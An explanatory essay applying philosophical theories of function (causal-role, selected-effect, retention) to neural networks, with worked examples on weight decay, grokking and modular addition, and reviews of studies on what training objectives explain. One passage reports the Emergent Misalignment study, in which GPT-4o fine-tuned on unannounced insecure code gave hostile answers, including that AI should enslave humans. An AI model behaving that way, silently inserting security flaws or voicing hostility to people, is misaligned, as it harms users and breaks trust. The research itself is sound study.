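Ablation can show that an induction head helps a language model continue repeated sequences. Whether that is the head's function depends on what a function is, and philosophers of biology have two main theories. On the causal-role theory, a researcher can work out a part's function from what the part does now. On the selected-effect theory, function depends on history, so the researcher would also need to know why training produced and kept the head.

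### Two theories of function

Robert Cummins set out the causal-role theory in 1975. To find a part's function, one picks something the whole system can do and asks what the part contributes to it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is its contribution to the body's ability to circulate oxygen. How a part came to exist makes no difference, so the theory applies unchanged to neural networks. If the ability is continuing repeated text, the induction head's function is to raise the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the text.

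The difficulty is that the analyst chooses which ability a causal-role function contributes to, so an accidental effect can count as a function. The cutoff in LLVM's sort routine accidentally hid faulty comparison functions, and this contributed to some programs' ability to run without crashing. Relative to that ability, hiding the faults was a causal-role function of the cutoff.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition rules out the hidden faults, but it also counts some effects that are not functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Wright's definition would wrongly make poisoning people the leak's function, because that effect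 explains why the leak is still there.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effect theory instead defines a part's function as what earlier parts of its kind did that caused selection to favour them. Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that Millikan's full definition is stricter. The part's ancestors must have had a characteristic that correlated with the effect, in a group that also contained things without the characteristic, and this correlation must help explain why the part exists. For example, hearts with a certain structure pumped blood more often than hearts with other structures, and the genes for that structure spread as a result.

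The philosopher Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, sets three requirements for any theory of function. It must separate functions from accidents, since a nose both helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is its function. It must account for how biologists use functions to explain why a part exists, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. And it must allow for malfunction, since a broken arm still has a function that it can't perform. The selected-effect theory meets all three requirements because it defines a part's function by past selection, which an injury doesn't change. The causal-role theory has trouble with malfunction because a part that has stopped contributing anything no longer has a causal role, and so has no function that it could fail to perform. Many defenders of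 selected effects, including Garson, nevertheless accept that biologists sometimes use "function" to mean only a causal role.

The difference matters for judging a network's mistakes. Suppose a letter mentions Anna Berg and later turns to Anna Holm. At the second "Anna", an induction head will raise the probability of "Berg". If the head's function is to promote whatever followed last time, it is working normally, even though the result is unhelpful in this text. If a damaged file had scrambled the head's weights so that it promoted random tokens, it would be malfunctioning. A researcher who knows only what the head does now has no standard for telling the two cases apart.

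### Functions without copying

On Millikan's theory, a thing can have a function of its own only if it is a copy or is produced by copies. Genes are copies of earlier genes, and those genes produce hearts. An induction head is not a copy of an earlier head, so on this theory it has no such function.

Garson thinks the restriction to copies is arbitrary. He defines a function as the activity that contributed to a trait's "differential reproduction, or to its differential retention, within a population". Differential retention means that some members of a group last longer than others because of what they do.

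His main example is the synapse, the connection between two neurons. In experiments in the 1960s, Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and this persisted even after the deprived eye could see again. If disuse alone had weakened the connections, depriving both eyes should have weakened the connections from each, but kittens deprived in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that connections from the two eyes compete, and that the active ones displace the others.

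Synapses don't copy themselves, but a neuron in such a kitten has connections only from the good eye because those connections carry visual information. Their effect explains why they are there, as it does for stripes. Garson concludes that anyone who accepts the selected-effect theory because it meets his three demands should accept functions that come from retention for the same reason.

Retention alone does not give a trait a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function. Garson argues that scattered rocks don't form a population, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. For rocks that grind against each other in a pile, he uses a measure called linkage, which is the number of pairs whose members affect each other's chances of survival, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible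 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. When several neurons connect to one muscle fibre in a newborn rat, only one is still connected two weeks later. Each connection's success means failure for all the others, so the linkage is close to 1.

Garson doesn't count every kind of learning as selection. Under Hebb's rule, a connection becomes stronger when the neurons at both ends are often active together, whether or not any other connection becomes weaker as a result. Garson holds that this alone creates no new functions, although it may amplify existing ones. His view makes it harder to argue that training gives a network's parts functions, because gradient descent also strengthens connections without an explicit contest between them. But unlike Hebb's rule, gradient descent changes a connection according to how the change affects the loss. Whether connections in a network also compete is a separate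 question.

### The case for requiring copies

Roloff defends Millikan's restriction. Three rocks piled so that they all touch have a linkage of 1, so they would count as a population by Garson's measure. So would rocks shaken in a container until they all collide, an example suggested by the critic Conley. Peter Schulte tried to repair the definition by requiring competition, in which one member does better in a way that harms another. But neurons also compete with other structures in the brain, and they depend on the survival of an animal that has rivals. Roloff finds nothing in the definition that picks out only the two connections Garson has in mind.

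Roloff also argues that retention explains less than reproduction. Reproduction can spread a trait through a population, whereas retention can only leave fewer survivors. A survivor also keeps nearly all its properties, not just those that helped it survive. Natural selection therefore explains why individuals have one trait rather than another, while retention explains only why a particular individual is still here. He concludes that functions from retention are at best a marginal case.

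This second argument is weaker for a neural network than for a synapse that either survives or disappears. Training changes an attention head's weights separately and gradually, so it can change what the head attends to without changing what it copies. The question is why the weights have their particular values, which is a question about traits.

For the brain, Roloff prefers Millikan's notion of a derived function. An octopus that meets a crab may attack or retreat, depending on which of two connections is stronger. If a crab hurts it, a mechanism in its brain weakens the connection that leads to attack. On Roloff's account, animals inherited a mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour. When this mechanism strengthens a connection, the connection derives its function from that of the mechanism, without needing a population or a lineage.

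The corresponding mechanism for a neural network is the training program, which engineers wrote to lower a loss. An induction head could derive a function from this program, namely lowering the loss on text that repeats itself. This would quickly settle whether the head has a function, but it would make that function depend on the engineers' purpose in running the program, even though they had no purpose for the head.

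Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), also relies on design. Rabiza calls deep learning systems "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning mechanisms defined by their purposes, and says that the organised activities of their components make up "teleofunctional capacities". Rabiza's reason is that people design computing systems to compute, which means to manipulate variables according to rules. But this is as true of a network before training, when its weights are random, as it is after training. A model that confidently gives a false answer may also have done every multiplication correctly, in which case it hasn't failed at computing. For the parts that form during training, such as a circuit that detects curves in images, Rabiza's evidence is what they contribute when researchers take the network apart and intervene on it. That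 evidence supports causal-role functions, and the fact that people design networks to compute doesn't turn these into a stronger kind of function.

### Functions and goals from feedback

Butlin argues more directly from learning to function, adapting an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea holds that when natural selection or learning from feedback makes a feature stable because of its effects, the feature gains the function of producing those effects. He includes learning because it too builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes in varying conditions.

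Butlin applies this to machine learning. In evolution, traits affect the environment in ways that determine how many offspring organisms have. In training, weights determine outputs, the outputs bring feedback, and the feedback determines which combinations of weights stay and which change. A feature of the network that becomes stable in this way has the function of doing whatever made it stable.

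This account needs neither copies nor a population. However, it avoids Boorse's gas leak counterexample mainly by listing the processes that can give things functions and leaving the leak off the list. Butlin gives a further reason to trust the list: learning has a function because it always comes from either natural selection or design. But for neural networks, this reason relies on the engineers who designed the learning process, and Roloff's preferred account also relies on engineers.

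Butlin also argues that a system can have parts with functions without having goals. He compares two networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives the correct label after each answer, and its answer doesn't affect which image comes next. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Its moves change what it sees next, and a move that scores no points now may be necessary for a high score later.

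DQN learns by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, training shifts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where taking a key earns 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate half of the way. The first time the system takes the key, the difference is 10, and the estimate for taking it rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The system now tends to open the door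 because of what doing so leads to.

Butlin holds that a system has goals when learning of this kind explains its outputs. A language model that has learned only to predict text has no goals, because during training its predictions don't affect the text that comes next, though its parts can still have functions. If a company then rewards the model for whole answers, in which each token becomes part of the next input, the model seems to meet his conditions. Butlin says a system can have a goal in this sense without having the goal in mind.

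Engineers could train a second network to imitate DQN by showing it the correct move for each screen, as they would show AlexNet the correct label. It might play just as well, but Butlin says it would have no goals, because the results of its moves never affected its training. If the two networks ended up with the same weights, nobody could find this difference by inspecting them. The same holds for functions on any historical theory, so an analyst needs the training record as well as the network to recover them.

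### Adjustment instead of random variation

On some theories, what a mental state represents depends on its function, so Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare training with natural selection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The most obvious difference is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They say this difference doesn't seem relevant, because both processes optimise something and so provide a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

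Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, count any process as variation and selection if it generates possible solutions by whatever means and retains the better ones over time. They are probably right not to require that the variation be random. If a drug company tested compounds that its chemists had reason to think promising, the survivors would still owe their place to how they performed. The definition doesn't require copying either, so a single-celled paramecium that meets an obstacle and tries directions until one is clear would qualify. Gradient descent would qualify too, but so would a route planner or a chess program that searches through moves. Few people would say that a route planner gives functions to the roads it selects, so a definition this broad can't show that training gives functions to a network's parts.

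A more serious difference is that gradient descent doesn't select among variants. Thompson's search tried many circuits and tended to drop the low scorers, whereas gradient descent makes a single change to the weights at each step, without ever producing the network with the opposite change. The basic procedure also doesn't go back to the old weights if the new ones do worse on the next batch of text.

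What remains is a causal connection between a weight's effects and its value. Leaving weight decay aside, a weight after $T$ steps is

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t$$

where $w_0$ is its random starting value and $g_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight at step $t$. If a weight starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.50, the difference of 0.48 is the sum of many steps, and each step depended on how the weight was affecting the loss at the time. This is as direct an explanation by effects as one could ask for, and it doesn't need any losers. Wright's original idea, that a thing's function explains why it is there, fits it well.

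Training explains less about a whole head than about a single weight. The slopes used in training measure what a tiny change to one weight would do while all the others stay fixed, rather than what the whole head does. Also, early in training there may not yet have been anything that counted as an induction head.

### What competes with what?

Garson's and Millikan's theories both require a group in which some members do better than others. Several things in machine learning could count as that group.

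The largest candidate for a selection process is the research community's stock of methods. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, treat the papers at each year's main conferences as a generation. Methods vary, authors take features from earlier papers, and some features spread while others die out. In their illustration, ReLU, a simple rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, becomes more common, while an older alternative, tanh, becomes rarer. This comes closer to Millikan's requirements than anything inside a network, because researchers do copy methods. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that they don't yet know what corresponds to genes.

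However, they classify training as development, the process by which an organism grows from its genes, rather than as part of this evolution. They compare the way training adjusts weights to the way blood vessels grow towards tissue that signals a need for oxygen, without a separate instruction for each vessel. On this view, competition between methods could explain why networks have attention layers, but not why a particular head in one of those layers continues repeated sequences. The explanation is also less needed for attention layers, because the people who introduced them published their reasons.

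Engineers also compare whole training runs. Nielson and Elton describe deep learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, gradient descent changes the weights, and in the outer loop, people or programs try different settings, such as the learning rate. The outer loop does have losers, since engineers discard runs with poor results. But they keep or discard whole networks, so Roloff's complaint about survivors applies fully here. If a team trains 20 models and all of them develop induction heads, choosing the best model can't explain why it has them. If only ten develop them and those ten score better, the choice helps explain why the chosen model has induction heads, but not how they arose.

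That leaves the weights within a single run. They share one loss, so what one part does affects the push on the others. For the loss used in language models, the push to raise the score of the correct token is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. When the model gives "burn" a probability of 0.25, the push is 0.75. Once an induction head has raised the probability to 0.95, the push is 0.05, and any other part that could have learned to predict "burn" here gets only a fifteenth of the earlier push. Parts of a network therefore interfere with each other much as synapses do. A smaller push doesn't by itself eliminate a part, but weight decay can eliminate parts that no longer do enough to lower the loss.

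### What gradient descent keeps

Write $\theta$ for a single weight and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay. Each step of training is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

The weight stops changing when the two terms in the brackets cancel, which happens when

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

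Now shrink this weight by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. To first order, which means ignoring effects proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and smaller, the loss changes by

$$-\varepsilon\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \varepsilon\lambda\theta^2$$

Under weight decay of strength $\lambda$, if a nonzero weight has come to rest, shrinking it would raise the loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, for example, a weight at rest at 0.5 must have a slope of −0.05, and shrinking it by 1 per cent would raise the loss by about 0.00025. At every step, decay shrinks the weight slightly and the slope of the loss restores it. The weight keeps its size because that size helps lower the loss, which is a clear case of retention through effects.

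Explaining weights by training alone gives every surviving weight the same function, lowering the loss. But the loss is an average over tokens, and so is its slope with respect to a weight, so a researcher can work out which tokens keep a weight at its current size. In an invented example, a slope of −0.05 might consist of −0.06 from tokens that complete a repeated sequence and +0.01 from all the others. The weight would then owe its size to repeated text, and its slightly harmful effect on other tokens would be a side effect. This is close to Garson's distinction between function and accident, and it rests on arithmetic rather than on an analyst's sense of what the weight would be good for.

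A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a slope of zero, so only decay acts on it. After $t$ steps, the fraction of its starting size that remains is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

If the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient, $\eta\lambda$, is $10^{-3}$, about 0.005 per cent of a useless weight remains after 10,000 steps of training. If $\eta\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$, 37 per cent remains after 1,000,000 steps. A useless weight halves about every 700 steps with the first setting and about every 700,000 with the second. A large weight is therefore good evidence of usefulness in the first network but poor evidence in the second, where it may be left over from its random starting value or from an earlier stage of training. Without weight decay, a weight that never affects the loss keeps its starting value.

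Decay can also turn interference between parts into competition of the kind Garson wants. Imagine two routes through a network that can both supply the same missing quantity, each made of two equal weights in series, so that their strengths multiply. Let $r$ be the error that remains and $c$ the efficiency of a route. If the loss is half the square of the error, each weight in the route grows in proportion to its size, at a rate of

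$$\eta\,(rc - \lambda)$$

per step. Take $\lambda$ = 0.01, with efficiencies of 1 and 0.8. While the error is large, both routes grow. The more efficient one stops growing only when the error has fallen to 0.01. At that point, $rc$ for the other route is 0.008, which is less than $\lambda$, so that route shrinks towards nothing. It could have survived on its own, with an error of 0.0125. It disappears because the better route is there, just as the connections from the kitten's deprived eye disappeared because of those from the other eye.

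The result depends on how the routes are built. If each is a single weight, the rule for weights at rest gives them sizes in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and both survive. The induction circuit has two heads in series, which is more like the case where only one route survives, but attention is much more complicated than multiplying two numbers. The toy case shows that gradient descent with weight decay can produce real competition between parts, but not how often this happens in a language model.

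The derivation also assumes simpler training than engineers normally use. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which nearly stops weight decay too, because decay is proportional to the learning rate. A weight that becomes useless late in training may then stay almost as large as it was. Training may also end long before the weights settle.

Many engineers use adaptive optimisers, which divide each weight's slope by a running measure of the recent size of its slopes. In the common version that applies decay separately, a weight settles where decay balances this rescaled slope. Shrinking a surviving weight still tends to raise the loss, but a larger weight no longer necessarily matters more to the loss than a smaller one.

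Normalisation layers cause a deeper problem. They rescale a network's internal activity to a standard size, so halving all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the output essentially the same. Shrinking these weights together therefore doesn't raise the loss. Yet if they were all at rest, shrinking them together by a fraction $\varepsilon$ would have to raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lambda$ times the sum of their squares, so they could all be at rest only if every one were zero. In practice they never come to rest in this sense. Decay keeps shrinking them while gradient steps enlarge them, and their overall size depends largely on the learning rate and the strength of decay. The size of such weights alone is therefore no evidence that training kept them for anything.

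Even where the rule holds, it describes only what keeps a weight in place at the end of training. An attention head could form because of one effect and persist because of another, as feathers may have kept animals warm before any could fly.

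## How much of a network do its objective and data explain?

The people who train a network at least know its training objective, data and architecture. If an analyst could use these to explain why the network is the way it is, they wouldn't need a designer's reasons. Some cognitive scientists have tried this with language models and predicted a surprising number of the models' mistakes.

### Predicting mistakes from the training problem

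The "teleological approach" of McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, starts from the problem that training poses for a language model. They describe the model by its training task (predicting the next word), its training distribution (text from the Internet) and its architecture (a neural network, which picks up statistics). Biologists reason in a similar way when they infer that a bird that buries seeds and digs them up months later needs a good memory for places. On tests of spatial memory, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do beat scrub jays, which rely on stored seeds much less. McCoy and colleagues expect trouble when people use a model for something other than its training task, much as a body plan that evolved for four legs gives humans back pain.

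When a task has only one right answer, probability ought not to matter. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 2, whatever the message. McCoy and colleagues predicted that, on such tasks, a language model would do better on a common version than on an equally simple rare one, and better when the right answer was probable as a piece of text. They predicted that the probability of the input would matter too, but less.

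They base the prediction about answers on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as text. With a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer, but a network's estimate of it is never perfect. Suppose the right answer fits 20 times better than a wrong one by the network's estimate, but the wrong one is 100 times more common as text. The wrong answer then scores 5 times as high as the right one. GPT-4, for example, decoded the odd name "Annathon" in one coded sentence as "Annabeth".

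For the experiments, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words to make a second set, and shuffled the words of those to make a third. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" turned into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted:

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
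|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into the usual form of Pig Latin, or a rare form | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a shift cipher | 21% | 11% |

The effect of the input was the least reliable, and GPT-3.5, an older model, showed no significant effect when it encoded the cipher.

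McCoy and colleagues cite the charge of storytelling that Gould and Lewontin made against biologists, and they answer it well by deriving their predictions from the training problem and then testing them on eleven tasks. The prediction about rare tasks would probably hold for networks with quite different objectives, because almost any learner does better at what it has practised more. The prediction about answers depends much more on next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it computes the two factors in Bayes' rule and multiplies them, which leaves the mechanism open.

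### When the objective changes

If the training problem explains a network's behaviour, a new objective should change that behaviour. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

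The model did much better on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. But it used far more tokens before answering when it worked with second letters, which suggests that the rare version was still harder. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting more difficult by starting every word with the letter i, the model again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the cipher also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

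McCoy and colleagues take this as support for their approach. They argue that the model improved because OpenAI had trained it to reason, and kept some old habits because it had probably also had a great deal of next-word training. That is plausible, but this is a weaker test than the first. OpenAI had not published the training details, and the approach gives no way to weigh one objective against another, so almost any mixture of improvement and old habits would have fitted. The approach predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Both models are also several generations old, so these percentages don't show how well current models decode ciphers.

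### Why a network uses one strategy and not another

An objective seems to explain least when a network does something that doesn't give the lowest loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case in small transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In one of the paper's three settings, the model receives a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. Every training sequence comes from one of a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of ball types.

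A memorizing strategy stores the training urns and works out which of them the balls probably came from. A generalizing strategy allows for any mixture and relies on the counts so far. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the first four balls drawn are three red and one white. The generalizing strategy adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts and gives red a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. The memorizing strategy calculates that the first urn is about 11 times as likely as the second and gives red a probability of 0.84.

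Memorizing gives the lower loss in training, because the balls always come from one of the stored urns. Yet transformers trained on many different urns behaved as if they were generalizing. Those trained on a moderate number generalized first and later switched to memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that treats behaviour as the best a learner can do given its goal and its limits. The limit that matters most here is a preference for simple solutions, since storing a long list of urns takes a more complicated program than counting balls. After $N$ training steps with $D$ urns, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

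$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much memorizing lowers the loss, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is how much more complicated memorizing is. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the trained networks' behaviour. Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network generalizes. It switches to memorizing when the two terms are equal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity term means the switch comes after four times as much training.

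The formula predicts the networks' outputs very well without using their weights. On average, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in a regression task, and its predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' own.

This is quite close to a design rationale in Ornburn and Rugaber's sense, because it sets out two alternatives and gives the grounds on which one beats the other. It is also better evidence than the study of intestinal crypts, because the alternative schedules there were imaginary, whereas this network uses one strategy and later the other. However, the preference for simplicity is an assumption about what training does, not part of the objective or the data. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each strategy's complexity by running ordinary file compressors on its code and data. They assume a relationship between this estimate and complexity inside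 a transformer, and they call that assumption a crucial limitation. They also chose tasks in which two known strategies account for nearly all the behaviour.

### One training set, a hundred different readers

Several strategies often fit ordinary data equally well, and then the objective can't determine which one a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much this can matter in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

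On new examples from the same source, the copies all had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to catch models that use shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can do well on the training data by assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words, or by taking some account of who did what to whom. Both methods give about the same loss because the training data contain too few cases where they disagree. Similarly, Thompson's evolved circuit could have met its objective by giving the higher output for either of the two tones.

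The copies that used the shortcut and those that did better had also learned distinct solutions, not random variations on one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 networks that found the two groups in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss, so gradual changes would have to make a network of one kind worse before turning it into the other.

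The objective and data still explain a lot about these networks. All 100 were right, or all 100 were wrong, on 72 per cent of the ordinary examples, and they behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of trick sentences. But the objective and data don't explain why one particular copy ignores word order. That depends on the random numbers and the shuffling used in its training, which nobody chose for a reason. More training pairs with swapped subjects and objects would probably have removed this difference between copies, but an analyst can only add data against a shortcut they already know about.

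### One task, several algorithms

Two networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. The best-studied example is modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and take the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these first and got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delay known as grokking.

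The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. If $w$ is the angle for the number 1, then $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, and the network stores its cosine and sine. It combines the two numbers by the trigonometric identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

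This score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, $w$ is 30°. To add 8 and 6, the network would turn 8 into 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 6 into 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, while 3 scores 0.866 and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would score almost the same. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with a different frequency. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113 apart, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

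The objective specifies none of this, since it rewards right answers however the network gets them. A lookup table would have done just as well on the training data. Weight decay is part of the explanation. It removed the memorized answers once the circular method had formed, and without some such penalty the network never learned to generalize. A mathematical result also favours circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a proof that this kind of solution maximizes the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one.

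However, a network can use the circles in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. They call the method described above "the clock". It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When they made the attention the same for every input, the network learned another method, which they call "the pizza".

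The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the halfway points for 8 + 6, 12 + 2 and 1 + 1 all lie on the line through 1 and 7, and so does the halfway point for any other pair that adds up to 2. A network can therefore find the answer from the line, as if working out which slice of a pizza the point is in. It needs absolute values for this, which its ordinary layers compute easily, but no multiplication of the inputs. The scores for an answer $c$ are

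$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for 8 + 6 and 10 + 4, which both come to 2 o'clock. The pizza method gives it 0.866 for 8 + 6 but 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network needs several circles to correct them. The network with fixed attention got 32.8 per cent of sums right using one circle and 91.4 per cent using three.

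The architecture explains much of the difference, which is consistent with the teleological approach. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply from one method to the other as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. But they report that small changes in the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm, that some networks run several imperfect versions side by side, and that others use methods with no circles. An architecture makes some algorithms easier to learn but doesn't always determine which one a network learns.

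Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles in the network that used the pizza method. On their own, these circles gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy and had little effect on the final answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles formed early to handle nearly opposite pairs and that weight decay later reduced their role. If so, someone who knew only the task and the finished network's performance could not explain why the circles are there.

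At a coarser level the networks do resemble each other. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes even an image-generating network that learned modular addition this way, representing pictures of the numbers by periodic features and combining those features by the same trigonometric identities. Numbers in modular arithmetic wrap around, so it isn't surprising that quite different networks represent them periodically. The data explain this representation fairly well, but not how a network computes with it.

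### What the training data appear to be for

Explaining a network by what its training examples are meant to teach can be badly misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as the examples would suggest, but it also misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

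In a comparison set of training examples, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the answers contained the same flawed code. A model trained on this set did not show the broad misbehaviour. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports the misbehaviour in several models, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

Unlike the differences among the 100 copies of BERT, the difference between these two models does come from the data. A reasonable explanation in hindsight is that a malicious assistant would give flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it, and a model can lower its loss by becoming more like such an assistant in general. But it could also lower its loss by learning only to write flawed code, and the examples don't determine which of these it will learn. Someone who tried to predict the result from the apparent purpose of the examples would have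 been wrong.

### What a theory of training could add

The objective and data are closer to a software requirements document than to a design rationale. The C++ standard explains why the sort function needs a fallback for the worst case, but not why it uses quicksort or switches methods at 16 items. Similarly, the objective and data can explain what is worth computing. For example, a language model does better if it favours probable text, and a network that adds hours on a clock does better if it represents numbers in a periodic form. Why a network uses one mechanism rather than another depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights, and on how they interact during training.

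In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that researchers will work out much of this interaction. The theory they expect, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics, would start from the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, including the starting weights. They see complexity as the obstacle, since researchers can already record every step of training. They note that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn, and that explaining how and why these form is still a large opportunity.

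They have some simple cases to build on. In networks without any nonlinear steps, researchers can solve the equations of training exactly under certain assumptions. If $s$ is the strength of a pattern in the data and $u$ is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

in suitable units of time. Take two patterns with strengths 2 and 1, and let the network start with 0.001 of each. It has learned half of the stronger pattern at time 1.9, when it has learned only about 4 per cent of the weaker one. The weaker pattern reaches the halfway point at time 3.5. This explains the order in which a network learns things, which the objective alone could not, because the finished network has learned both.

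Simon and colleagues also reproduce an experiment closer to the problem of clocks and pizzas, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a small number, the weights of its units grew and lined up with the three units of the smaller network. With a large multiplier, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. An analyst would find three clear groups of units in the first case and none in the second. Theory explains this difference, because with a large multiplier tiny changes to the weights are enough to change the output, so the units never have to specialise.

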